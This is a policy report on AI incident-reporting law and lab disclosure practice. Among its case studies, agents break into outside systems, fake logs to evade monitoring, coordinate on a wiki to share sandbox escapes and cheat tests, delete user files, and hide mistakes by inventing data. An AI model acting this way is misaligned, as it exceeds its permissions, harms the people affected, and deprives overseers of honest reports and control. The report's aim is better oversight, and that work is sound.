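The deadlines in days come from the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies sign voluntarily. The Code also sets a deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", which is not on the Act's list. Such breaches include cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, whether by a person or by the model itself. But the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority in any conflict, so a company could argue that a breach with no other serious harm is not a serious incident.

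| | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, for companies that signed |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations |
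| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | No separate deadline |
| Follow-up reports | Optional | Optional | At least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| Near misses | No duty | No duty | Only as background to a serious incident |

The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a lab could delay its report by investigating slowly. New York mostly prevents this by starting the 72 hours as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. In the EU, the deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

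A first report to California needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The EU also asks who was harmed, what led to the incident and how the company responded, but companies can mark information as missing and send it later. Wei and Heim think such phased reporting may suit severe AI incidents, because officials can decide whether to act while the company is still investigating.

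New York can fine a large developer up to $1m for a first failure to report and up to $3m for each later one. The statute sets $1m as the maximum for a first violation, though DWT describes it as the starting point. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue is above $500m, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### One event under three sets of rules

Suppose that on 1 March 2027, a lab finds that one of its agents left a hacking test, entered an outside company's system and copied some files. Nobody was injured, and the company lost little money.

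In California, the lab probably has nothing to report. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and copying a few files does far less than a billion dollars of damage. The lab would have to report the event only if the agent had also deceived the lab in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The result is the same under New York's definition, so the state's faster deadline makes no difference.

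Under the EU Code, the lab must send the AI Office a first report by 6 March if the breach was serious. The Code doesn't explain how to judge seriousness, and the lab makes the first judgment. One company might count any unauthorised entry by an autonomous agent as serious, while another might not if the entry involved only a few unimportant files.

Small changes to the event can change the answer:

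| What happened | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent copied some files | Probably no report | Probably no report | 5 days, if the breach was serious |
| It also faked its logs to avoid the lab's monitoring | 15 days, if this showed materially increased catastrophic risk | 72 hours, on the same condition | 5 days, if the breach was serious |
| The system belonged to a hospital, and a patient died as a result | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days for a serious breach, 10 for the death |
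| The agent tried several passwords, failed and gave up | No report | No report | No report |

The agent in the last row behaved as badly as the agent in the first. It failed because the company had good passwords, and its next target may have weaker ones. A government that wants to know what models tend to do would learn almost as much from the failed attempt as from the successful one.

### How the rules worked in 2026

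California's rules had their first serious test when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told state lawmakers that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the local news site Mission Local. His office later said the law isn't meant to require a report for every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

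This was clearly right for most of the definition, since the breach killed and injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars of damage. The clause on deception is less clear. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's test measured hacking. METR's later report found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like an attempt to defeat monitoring.

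METR published that finding about two weeks after Snow spoke, so his office may not have known about it. Even with this evidence, OpenAI could have argued that the deception did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and the law gives no test for deciding whether it did. The law should be clear enough that a lab can tell without a lawyer whether to report hundreds of agents breaking into another company.

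Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Outsiders can't easily check, because a company with no qualifying incident files nothing, and any reports companies file are exempt from public records requests. The state will publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, but its first summary could accurately list no incidents even if AI agents broke into several companies in the year it covers.

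A spokesperson for the governor told Mission Local that the state designed SB 53 to be updated as threats change. The law requires a yearly review of the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not of the definition that excluded the Hugging Face breach.

Europe received at least one report that California's law would not have required. On 7 September, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about agents that had used a German wiki as a message board. A spokesperson would not say when the report had arrived, according to EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. Reuters had revealed the incident on 4 September, so it is unclear whether the European reporting duty informed officials before they could read about it in the news.

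It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the wiki incident. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* explains that the agents were allowed to read the site but not to post on it, and got round the restrictions. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* argues that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit cleanly into any of the EU's categories. The Code sets no reporting deadline for misbehaviour, however worrying, that causes neither a security breach nor serious harm.

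The Code sets the 15-day and two-day deadlines, although *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) attributes them to the Act. A company that hasn't signed the Code only has to meet the Act's requirement to report without undue delay, which is hard for an official to enforce against a company that hasn't reported by the sixth day.

The Commission also told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on its agents' misuse of RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The headline presents this as a breach of EU rules, but the article acknowledges that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

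Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that in October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' hacks, and lawyers were disputing how far the EU AI Act reaches. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If so, the EU's advantage over California depends partly on what the agent does in each incident.

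*Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), the European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medicine or policing, but not the separate duty for general-purpose models. More guidance on that duty would help.

### The case for a wider duty

Companies have many more near misses than disasters. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. A regulator that required reports only of major harm would have missed more than 99% of these incidents. AI incidents may follow a different pattern, but a government that requires reports only after someone is injured could also miss many of them.

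Mandatory reporting can also make companies more careful. One study that Wei and Heim describe found that identity theft complaints fell by about 10% on average when US states required companies to report data breaches to their attorneys general. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had taken the key too. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by about 13% in states that closed this loophole. California's definition of an AI incident has larger gaps than the encryption exemption did.

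In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Lehane later said the company wanted developers to have to notify the affected party promptly in writing if a model gets past another organisation's security controls without permission during development or testing, and materially accesses, changes or destroys protected systems or confidential information.

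OpenAI's proposed rule would cover the hypothetical incident with the copied files, which is a clear improvement on present law. But the notice would go to the victim, and OpenAI did not ask for a matching report to the state. The rule would also not cover the agent that tried several passwords and failed. OpenAI separately supports federal reporting of other serious incidents, though in September it was still working out which ones to include. After an embarrassing summer, OpenAI has reasons to propose a rule it finds acceptable, so legislators should treat the proposal as a minimum.

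Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like the wiki incident. He said legislators should expand them so that the public hears about the next one, whichever company it comes from. OpenAI's dealings with Congress support his doubts about voluntary disclosure. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them says the company refused to answer.

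No amendment to California's definition seems to have passed by early December. The four California bills that OpenAI endorsed in September concern independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and screening synthetic DNA orders. None of them directly addressed the gap OpenAI had pointed out a few weeks earlier.

New York's new office may be able to require reports of near misses by regulation, without a new law. The New York State Senate's text lets the office consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. A company might challenge such a rule in court for going beyond what the legislature intended. DWT notes that California's agency has no comparably broad power to make rules.

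### What a wider duty could cost

Too many reports can be nearly as useless as too few. The first pass of Anthropic's large transcript search flagged 9.2 million transcripts and led to no new serious case. If the law had required a report on each one, and an official could read 200 a day, around 200 officials would have needed a year to read them all, and they would probably have been tired by the time they reached an important report.

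Vague rules cause a different problem, because companies can exploit them. Wei and Heim describe how US carmakers did this when it was unclear which safety documents they had to give a regulator. The carmakers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety, and one company later recalled vehicles for exactly the problems the regulator had identified. A duty to report "concerning behaviour" by an AI model would encourage similar denials. It would also put careful companies at a disadvantage, because they would report doubtful cases and look worse than rivals that reported none.

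A government's collection of reports on unrepaired flaws would attract hackers, as a coordination centre's would. California and New York both limit access to reports on internal use and keep incident reports out of public records, but officials in both states may share reports with other parts of government. The first report should therefore leave out how to exploit the flaw unless an official needs that information to protect someone.

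Small companies' worry about cost is a weaker objection to the existing laws, because very few companies train models with more than 10^26 operations, and those that do can afford staff to file the reports. Duplication is a more realistic problem. Wei and Heim report that 22 US federal agencies have created at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of which overlap. California and New York have planned for this by allowing developers to follow an equivalent federal rule instead, if the state approves it, though developers would still have to send New York a copy of each report.

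Companies may also respond to a reporting duty by writing less down. Wei and Heim cite evidence that firms sometimes keep fewer records when they fear that a court will see them. Keeping fewer records would be especially harmful in AI, because an investigator may have little else to work from. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission tries to reassure companies that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but nobody knows yet whether this will hold in practice.

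### How to design the reporting system

Governments could answer these objections by demanding fast reports on a few serious events and collecting the rest in a simpler way. Wei and Heim, who studied incident reporting in nine US industries, found a more basic reason to separate the two. A government may want reports to learn from mistakes or to punish them, and one system rarely does both well, because an engineer who expects a fine will not volunteer that a test nearly went wrong.

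Aviation is the usual model for learning from reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines, but NASA, which has no regulatory role, runs the system. NASA removes the reporter's identity, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone. The aviation industry also helped to design the system.

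A similar system for US railways, also run by NASA, failed. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it didn't work. Wei and Heim doubt that AI would follow aviation's example, because AI companies compete fiercely and dislike sharing technical details. AI companies' employees also have almost no unions, and unions help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes.

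Low participation would do even more damage in AI, where a handful of companies build the strongest models. If one doesn't take part, the government may miss a fifth of the relevant information. Near-miss reporting should therefore be mandatory for frontier labs, but without penalties for what they report. Wei and Heim note that such systems are usually voluntary but can be mandatory, and that experts agree companies should not be punished for reporting their own near misses.

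A workable rule would list specific events, so that a lab doesn't have to decide whether something is "serious". A lab could have to report within three days, whether or not anyone suffered harm, if a model does any of the following without permission:

- leaves the computing environment it was supposed to stay in
- enters or tries to enter another organisation's system
- disables, evades or deceives the lab's monitoring

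This rule would have covered the Hugging Face breach, the hacks in Irregular's tests and the agent that failed to guess a password. It should also produce a manageable number of reports if each one covers a whole incident. METR's pilot with four large labs documented 44 incidents, and one small office could read that many reports in a week.

Quarterly totals would be enough for less serious near misses. California already receives summaries of the risks from internal use of models, so labs could add the totals to those. Each lab should also state how many transcripts it searched and how it searched them. Otherwise the lab that looks least carefully will report the fewest near misses, and officials may mistake it for the safest.

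Labs don't have all the information, so outsiders need a way to report risks too. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page describes a California portal that accepts confidential reports from both developers and members of the public. The state must review the developers' reports but doesn't have to review the public's. This seems backwards, since developers have a financial interest in what they report and members of the public usually don't.

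### Warning governments before any harm

Near-miss reporting begins only after something goes wrong. A lab may know months earlier that its new model can do something dangerous, and a government could use that time to prepare. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes a system for giving governments this early warning. A dual-use capability is one that people could use for good or harm, such as finding weaknesses in software.

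Under their proposal, anyone who found evidence of such a capability would report it to a central coordinator, voluntarily or because the law required it. The coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to study the danger and respond. For example, if a lab found that its model could break into the software that runs water pumps, the coordinator could warn the pumps' makers and the agency that protects water supplies, so that they could repair the software before the lab released the model.

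*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Kolt and colleagues, made a similar proposal the same year. It called for labs to report safety-critical information to people in government, industry and civil society, so that developers could manage risks better and policymakers could write more precise rules. A government that learns of a capability before an attack also has more time to write its rules.

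The main difficulty with early warnings is that many will be false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government receives ten warnings a year, spends $2m preparing for each, and only one of the ten dangers is real. If early preparation prevents $100m of harm from that one, the system is worth its $20m cost. But officials who have prepared for nine dangers that never arrived may be slow to prepare for the tenth. The coordinator should therefore publish how its past warnings turned out, so that officials can judge whether its warnings deserve attention.

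President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to give the federal government the safety test results of their most powerful models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California law requires companies to send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and New York law soon will too. These summaries can reveal a dangerous capability before a model is released. Companies need the agreement of New York's office, but not California's, to report less often than every three months. Neither law requires the state to pass a warning on to people who could use it.

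In July 2026, the US government came closer to O'Brien and colleagues' design when it set up a group through which AI developers and essential services share software vulnerabilities that AI has found. The insurance trade publication Carrier Management reports that the group includes developers of open-source models and aims to keep companies from duplicating each other's work. The group followed a June order from President Trump to the Treasury, the National Cyber Director's office, the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency.

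The group can get a report about a vulnerable program to the hospital or bank that uses it, which is very useful when models can find weaknesses faster than people can repair them. But it handles only flaws that AI finds in other software, so a lab whose model has learned to deceive its monitors would need to report that elsewhere.

### Voluntary agreements

Governments can also learn about models by testing them. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after their release. The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work. Government testers can find things a lab missed or would have preferred to leave out of a summary, and they may have secret information about weapons and foreign hackers that no lab has.

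However, testing a model doesn't oblige the lab to report what happens afterward. An institute that examines a model in May won't know what the model did in the lab's own systems in June unless the lab tells it. Labs and governments could fix this by adding a sentence to each testing agreement requiring the lab to report any escape or break-in involving a model the institute has tested. Because the US institute is not a regulator, it could also be a good place to send reports of near misses, much as NASA is for aviation.

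Companies made a broader promise on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments and explains that "super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. According to the December 2026 Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

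None of those deadlines covers reporting incidents to the government. An auditor could still make reporting more honest by checking whether a lab's list of incidents matches its records. That depends on the auditor's access, and on whether it may tell the government about a break-in the lab didn't report or may tell only the lab, which pays its fees. The January standards would be a good place to settle both questions.

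In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's November article *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the call sets no deadlines and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

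This promise adds little in France for a company that has signed the EU's Code, which already sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. It could matter more in Canada, which was not among the places where Wei and Heim found mandatory reporting in 2025. If an American lab's AI agent broke into a Canadian hospital's systems, Canadian officials would have a reason to expect an alert, but the promise sets no deadline for it.

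## Telling affected parties, users and the public

If an AI agent has broken into an organisation's server, the lab needs to tell that organisation first, because the way in may still be open. Users come next, so that they can change a setting or check their work. The public can usually wait a few days longer, but it needs enough evidence to judge whether the lab is handling its models well. A lab that prepares one announcement for all three will probably tell the affected organisation too late.

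### Notice to the people affected

In June 2026, OpenAI had an AI agent research medical spending in Australia in an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The breach occurred on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Australia.

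The portal held national totals and no patients' medical histories or bank details, according to Jose and Thomas (2026) in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*. The government still considered the breach serious. The site had blocked the agent, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer".

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI found the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 30 days later. The notice arrived at 2.42am on 10 September, in an email to an address for security tips from the public. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news reached Prime Minister Albanese's office nine days after the email, and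 he told the public on 24 September.

OpenAI attributed the 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This is a poor reason for waiting, because OpenAI was working from its own records, while Services Australia could examine the server itself. The agency confirmed the flaw four days after reading the email, including a weekend. According to the email, the model had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password. Unless someone had already fixed the flaw, other attackers could have used it throughout the 30 days.

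The email contained most of what a security team would want to know. It described the kinds of files the model had read and a small test file the model had created, and it reported no evidence of access to patient records or of deleted data. But OpenAI called this a "security vulnerability" and sent it through the channel for outside vulnerability reports, so it waited in the ordinary queue. A lab should phone the incident team about an intrusion that has already happened. If it doesn't know whom to call, it can start with the country's cyber security agency.

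Australia caused some of the delay itself. Its systems had not detected the breach, and staff were slow to pass on the message after reading it. A lab should plan for such delays, especially with small organisations that have no security team.

A first notice to a victim should give the time of the intrusion, the addresses the agent used, the files it read or changed, and a phone number that is staffed day and night. It should also say what the lab doesn't know yet. The victim can then save its logs, fix the vulnerability and look for other intruders. Many organisations keep detailed logs for only a few months, so a notice that arrives after 84 days may come shortly before those logs are deleted.

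OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports. He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, update them regularly and support laws requiring such reports.

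### What users need

Users need to know which versions have a flaw, what triggers it, what to change today, and whether to recheck work they have already done, but they rarely need a full account of the flaw.

OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent, although OpenAI had warned of risks. A general warning that an agent may be destructive gives users little to act on. A lab would help them more by advising them to back up their files, remove the agent's permission to delete, and let it work on a copy.

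Some flaws affect work that users have already finished. On 9 July, OpenAI discovered that many instances of GPT-5.6 Sol had left themselves instructions during training to hide mistakes from the user. The instructions included inventing missing historical data, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). OpenAI published this 69 days later, while people were using the model. A flaw in training doesn't prove that the released model behaves the same way, but someone who had used it to compile ten years of sales figures would probably have wanted to know in July so they could check some of them.

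Waiting for a repair before warning users can be expensive. In the earlier hotel example, 1,500 customers a day lost their bookings, at a cost of $150 each. Suppose the repair takes ten days, and 40% of hotels would respond to an immediate warning by making the assistant ask before it cancels anything. The warning would save 6,000 bookings and $900,000 without giving attackers any useful information.

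A warning about the attachment filter would also help attackers, so the developer should probably delay the warning if the repair is quick. If the repair will take two months, the developer can switch off attachments for everyone and explain why afterwards.

Warnings about a model's flaws have to reach people who don't read research blogs. A lab can email the businesses that build on its model and show a notice inside the product. A hotel that builds on the model then has to tell its guests, since the lab doesn't know who they are.

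### The wiki incident

Labs find it easiest to stay silent when a model's misbehavior has no obvious victim. DSEwiki, a German site for software developers, had received about 20 edits in the decade before OpenAI's agents began posting there on 24 May 2026. The agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on the site, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Posts on other sites, such as Uncyclopedia, bring the total to about 18,000.

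The agents were doing timed tasks that involved looking things up on the web. They used the wiki to pass each other answers, and some tried to work out how the questions were chosen so they could predict the next ones. They also shared ways to escape their sandboxes. When a moderator started deleting the posts in June, backup pages appeared.

On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the site the way a person would. The posting stopped the next day. Nolan says the episode lasted roughly two months, which doesn't fit these dates.

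The public learned of it on 4 September, 75 days after those visits, when Reuters reported the findings of independent researchers who had rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, but that denial doesn't cover executives outside the legal team.

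OpenAI explained that it had treated misalignment largely as a research question, to be written up in documents such as system cards. It added that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment of this kind. This explanation has some merit, since even the EU's rules don't clearly cover a wiki full of agents' posts. But OpenAI didn't need an industry standard to contact a moderator who was cleaning up after its agents. OpenAI said that in September it was still notifying parties its models had affected in less significant ways.

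### OpenAI's disclosure process

In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) listed no information on any framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI announced one on 16 September 2026, eleven days after it acknowledged the wiki incident. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced the process, which works like this:

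1. Any employee can flag a case and ask OpenAI to consider publishing it.
2. Technical staff investigate what happened, what remains uncertain and whether to publish. They also check whether OpenAI should privately notify anyone outside the company first.
3. The case goes on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if the case is ready and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations have no fixed timetable.
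4. An employee who wants a case published but is overruled can take it to senior leadership.

*OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the process favours publication even when a case's significance is uncertain. According to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026), a case can come from any stage between development and deployment, and it need not have harmed anyone or be part of a pattern. The wiki incident would surely have qualified, because the list of reportable problems includes spontaneous coordination between AI systems.

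The slow track is the weak part because it has no deadline, and speed matters most in cases with outside victims. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), the track is meant for complex cases, especially those involving third parties, and OpenAI has said the Hugging Face attack would have gone there.

OpenAI says its security and legal obligations come first when a case affects a third party. It aims to publish an initial notice as soon as possible, but may delay it if, for example, a model has found an unknown vulnerability in widely used software (Outlook India's *You Are Freed*). This is a fair reason to delay telling the public, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI has no deadline for telling the victim. OpenAI could promise to do that within 24 hours.

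### The first 19 cases

OpenAI published six cases with the new process. By 16 October it had published 19, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

The first six cases were fairly old. OpenAI had known about the newest for 38 days and about several others for 114 days (roughly 80 working days), according to the discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. The new process allows 12 working days for a case that needs only a minor investigation.

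One of the incidents happened long before OpenAI discovered it. An unreleased model had found the right answer to a question about large lakes, but its instructions called for a citation from the web, so it uploaded its own file online and cited that. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates an incident of this kind to October 2025. OpenAI discovered the case about seven months later, in May 2026, and published it almost four months after that, in September. The new deadlines shorten only the second delay, because they start when an employee flags a case.

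The four cases published in October involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but took months to find and disclose them. A case from May or June was 15 to 24 weeks old when it was published on 16 October.

To its credit, OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so old cases will probably keep appearing. A fairer test of the process is how quickly OpenAI publishes what its agents do from now on. News of the 20 September escape reached the press within days, which is encouraging, although OpenAI could hardly have hidden that it had stopped its most important training.

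OpenAI still decides what to publish. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called the process a step in the right direction but said it remained internal and voluntary (CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*). An appeal to senior leadership won't reassure an employee who believes that senior leaders want the case kept quiet, as some reportedly did with the wiki. OpenAI could let employees appeal to a board committee or to the outside assessors who now work inside the company.

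Readers also can't tell how much they are missing. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI said the first six cases were not comprehensive and did not reflect the full range of severity. It also warned against using them to judge how often its models misbehave. That warning is correct, so the public still doesn't know how often they do.

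OpenAI could report how many cases employees flagged each quarter, how many it published or rejected, and how long the oldest open investigation had been running. If employees flagged 60 cases and OpenAI published 15, readers could ask about the other 45.

Even good totals of reported cases will become harder to interpret. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning. If the number falls next year, the models may be behaving better, or OpenAI may be catching less of the misbehaviour.

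### How the labs compare

The table shows how many days three labs took to pass on what they had found, counted from when each lab knew its model was involved. Most of the incidents appear earlier in this report.

| Incident | Until the affected party heard from the lab | Until the public heard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Same day | 1 day |
| Anthropic, three breaches in tests | 3 days | 6 days |
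| OpenAI, Medicare | 30 days | 44 days, from the Australian government |
| Google, three breaches in tests | Not public | About 7 weeks, after a newspaper report |
| OpenAI, wiki | Not public | At least 75 days, from outside researchers |

OpenAI disclosed one incident quickly and two slowly. In the fast case, Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit, so OpenAI had little to gain by waiting. In the slow cases, OpenAI's role was not yet public and, as Nolan reports, the company stayed silent even though two members of Congress had asked it about similar incidents. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a lab most needs firm deadlines when the public hasn't yet connected it to an incident.

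The Indian Express points out that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese lab Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened. Nearly all of Anthropic's delay came before the company searched its records. Google tells only the victims and the authorities, which may serve victims well but leaves the public to judge Google's models without some of the most relevant evidence.

### How much to publish

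People in software security usually publish the details of a flaw once a fix exists. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned AI researchers against assuming that the same practice suits their field. They argue that whether publishing does more good than harm depends on whether attackers could have discovered the knowledge themselves, and whether defenders can use it to protect everyone who needs protection.

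Disclosing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, because the maker can send all its customers a patch. But if someone publishes a better way to imitate a person's voice, no patch can protect everyone who might be fooled by a phone call. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that AI researchers should also learn from fields other than software security and write disclosure rules suited to AI.

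Supporters of openness reply that critics tend to overestimate how much publication adds to the risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that the risk from models anyone can download should be compared with what people can already do using existing technology. They found too little research to say how large the difference was. The same comparison also makes sense for a report on a flaw.

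For example, anyone who came across the wiki could read the methods the agents had posted for escaping a sandbox, including a trick that made blocked internet requests look legitimate. By saying nothing, OpenAI kept this information mainly from other labs' security teams, who had no reason to look there.

Openness also helps because a lab doesn't always know who the defenders are. Anthropic found its own breaches because OpenAI had publicly announced the Hugging Face attack. A private warning would have reached only the companies OpenAI thought to warn.

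These arguments are weaker for a jailbreak that helps people make a biological weapon. Few attackers could find it on their own, and it may work on models whose developers can no longer repair them. Shevlane and Dafoe's caution applies much more to this case than to a wiki, so the two can have different policies.

AI models can also use what a lab publishes. They learn from public text during training, and some can look things up during a test. OpenAI reports that some of the agents in the July attack learned how to cheat on ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking, from its research paper and public code. Researchers publish such material so that others can examine and reuse a test.

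A lab can reduce this problem by publishing what a test measures and how the model did, while sharing the questions and scoring code only with outside reviewers. When it retires the test, it can publish those too. It can also add an agreed marker to the text it publishes, telling developers to leave that text out of their training data. This works only if developers check for the marker, and it won't appear when other people quote the text. Several news outlets, for example, reprinted an unreleased OpenAI model's message to its future self that it was "freed" from the roles that bind other chatbots.

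| Detail | Who can use it | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, when, and to what kind of system | Other labs and possible victims | Publish early |
| An unrepaired flaw in someone's software | Its maker, but also attackers | Tell the maker, and publish after the repair |
| A jailbreak that helps with weapons | Other labs, but also attackers | Share privately and never publish the method |
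| Test questions and scoring code | Reviewers, but also future models | Show to reviewers until the test is retired |
| How many cases the lab found and how it searched | Anyone judging the lab | Publish regularly |

The figures in the last row get too little attention. They help attackers very little, so a lab that withholds them is probably protecting its reputation. A report should also describe the controls that were in place, so that readers can weigh different explanations of what went wrong. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic precautions would have prevented many of these incidents, while OpenAI blames both its controls and the unexpectedly fast progress of its models.

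### Redactions, early notices and corrections

A lab that leaves something out should mark the gap and give a reason, such as an unrepaired flaw, a victim's privacy or the security of a test. It should also say when the reason will expire. A flaw stops being a good reason soon after it is repaired, but a victim's privacy may remain one for years. If the lab doesn't explain an omission, readers can't tell whether it had a good reason or was avoiding embarrassment. Readers couldn't tell which was true when Anthropic withheld caveats on six of ten security measures without explanation.

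An affected third party should have some say in what the lab publishes. OpenAI intends to give third parties advance notice of any report that would identify them, even if OpenAI's model crossed no security boundary. That would give a hospital, for example, time to prepare for worried patients. The hospital shouldn't be able to veto the report, because its patients may need to know too.

Early notices will sometimes be wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab immediately warns ten organisations and two of the warnings are false alarms, each costing $20,000 in wasted work. In each of the other eight cases, waiting a month would have given another attacker a 2% chance of using the same hole and doing $5m of damage. The early warnings avoid $800,000 of expected harm at a cost of $40,000. Waiting would be worthwhile only if false alarms were far more common or far more expensive.

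The first notice should separate what the lab knows from what it suspects, and give a date for the next update. On 24 September, Albanese could say only that the agent might have affected three other health-related websites. Within five days, OpenAI had named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). If OpenAI had called on 11 August about Medicare alone, it would have needed to give the same kind of update later, but Services Australia would have had another month to protect its server.

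Corrections are easier to follow if each case has a permanent number and the lab keeps old versions online. Software flaws often get such a number through the CVE system, but OpenAI's policy for assigning CVE numbers excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model behaviour. OpenAI could give its misalignment reports their own numbers instead.

The lab should also send each correction directly to everyone who received the original notice. This matters most when the correction reports a more serious problem, because an agency that was told nobody had accessed its patient records may have stopped investigating.
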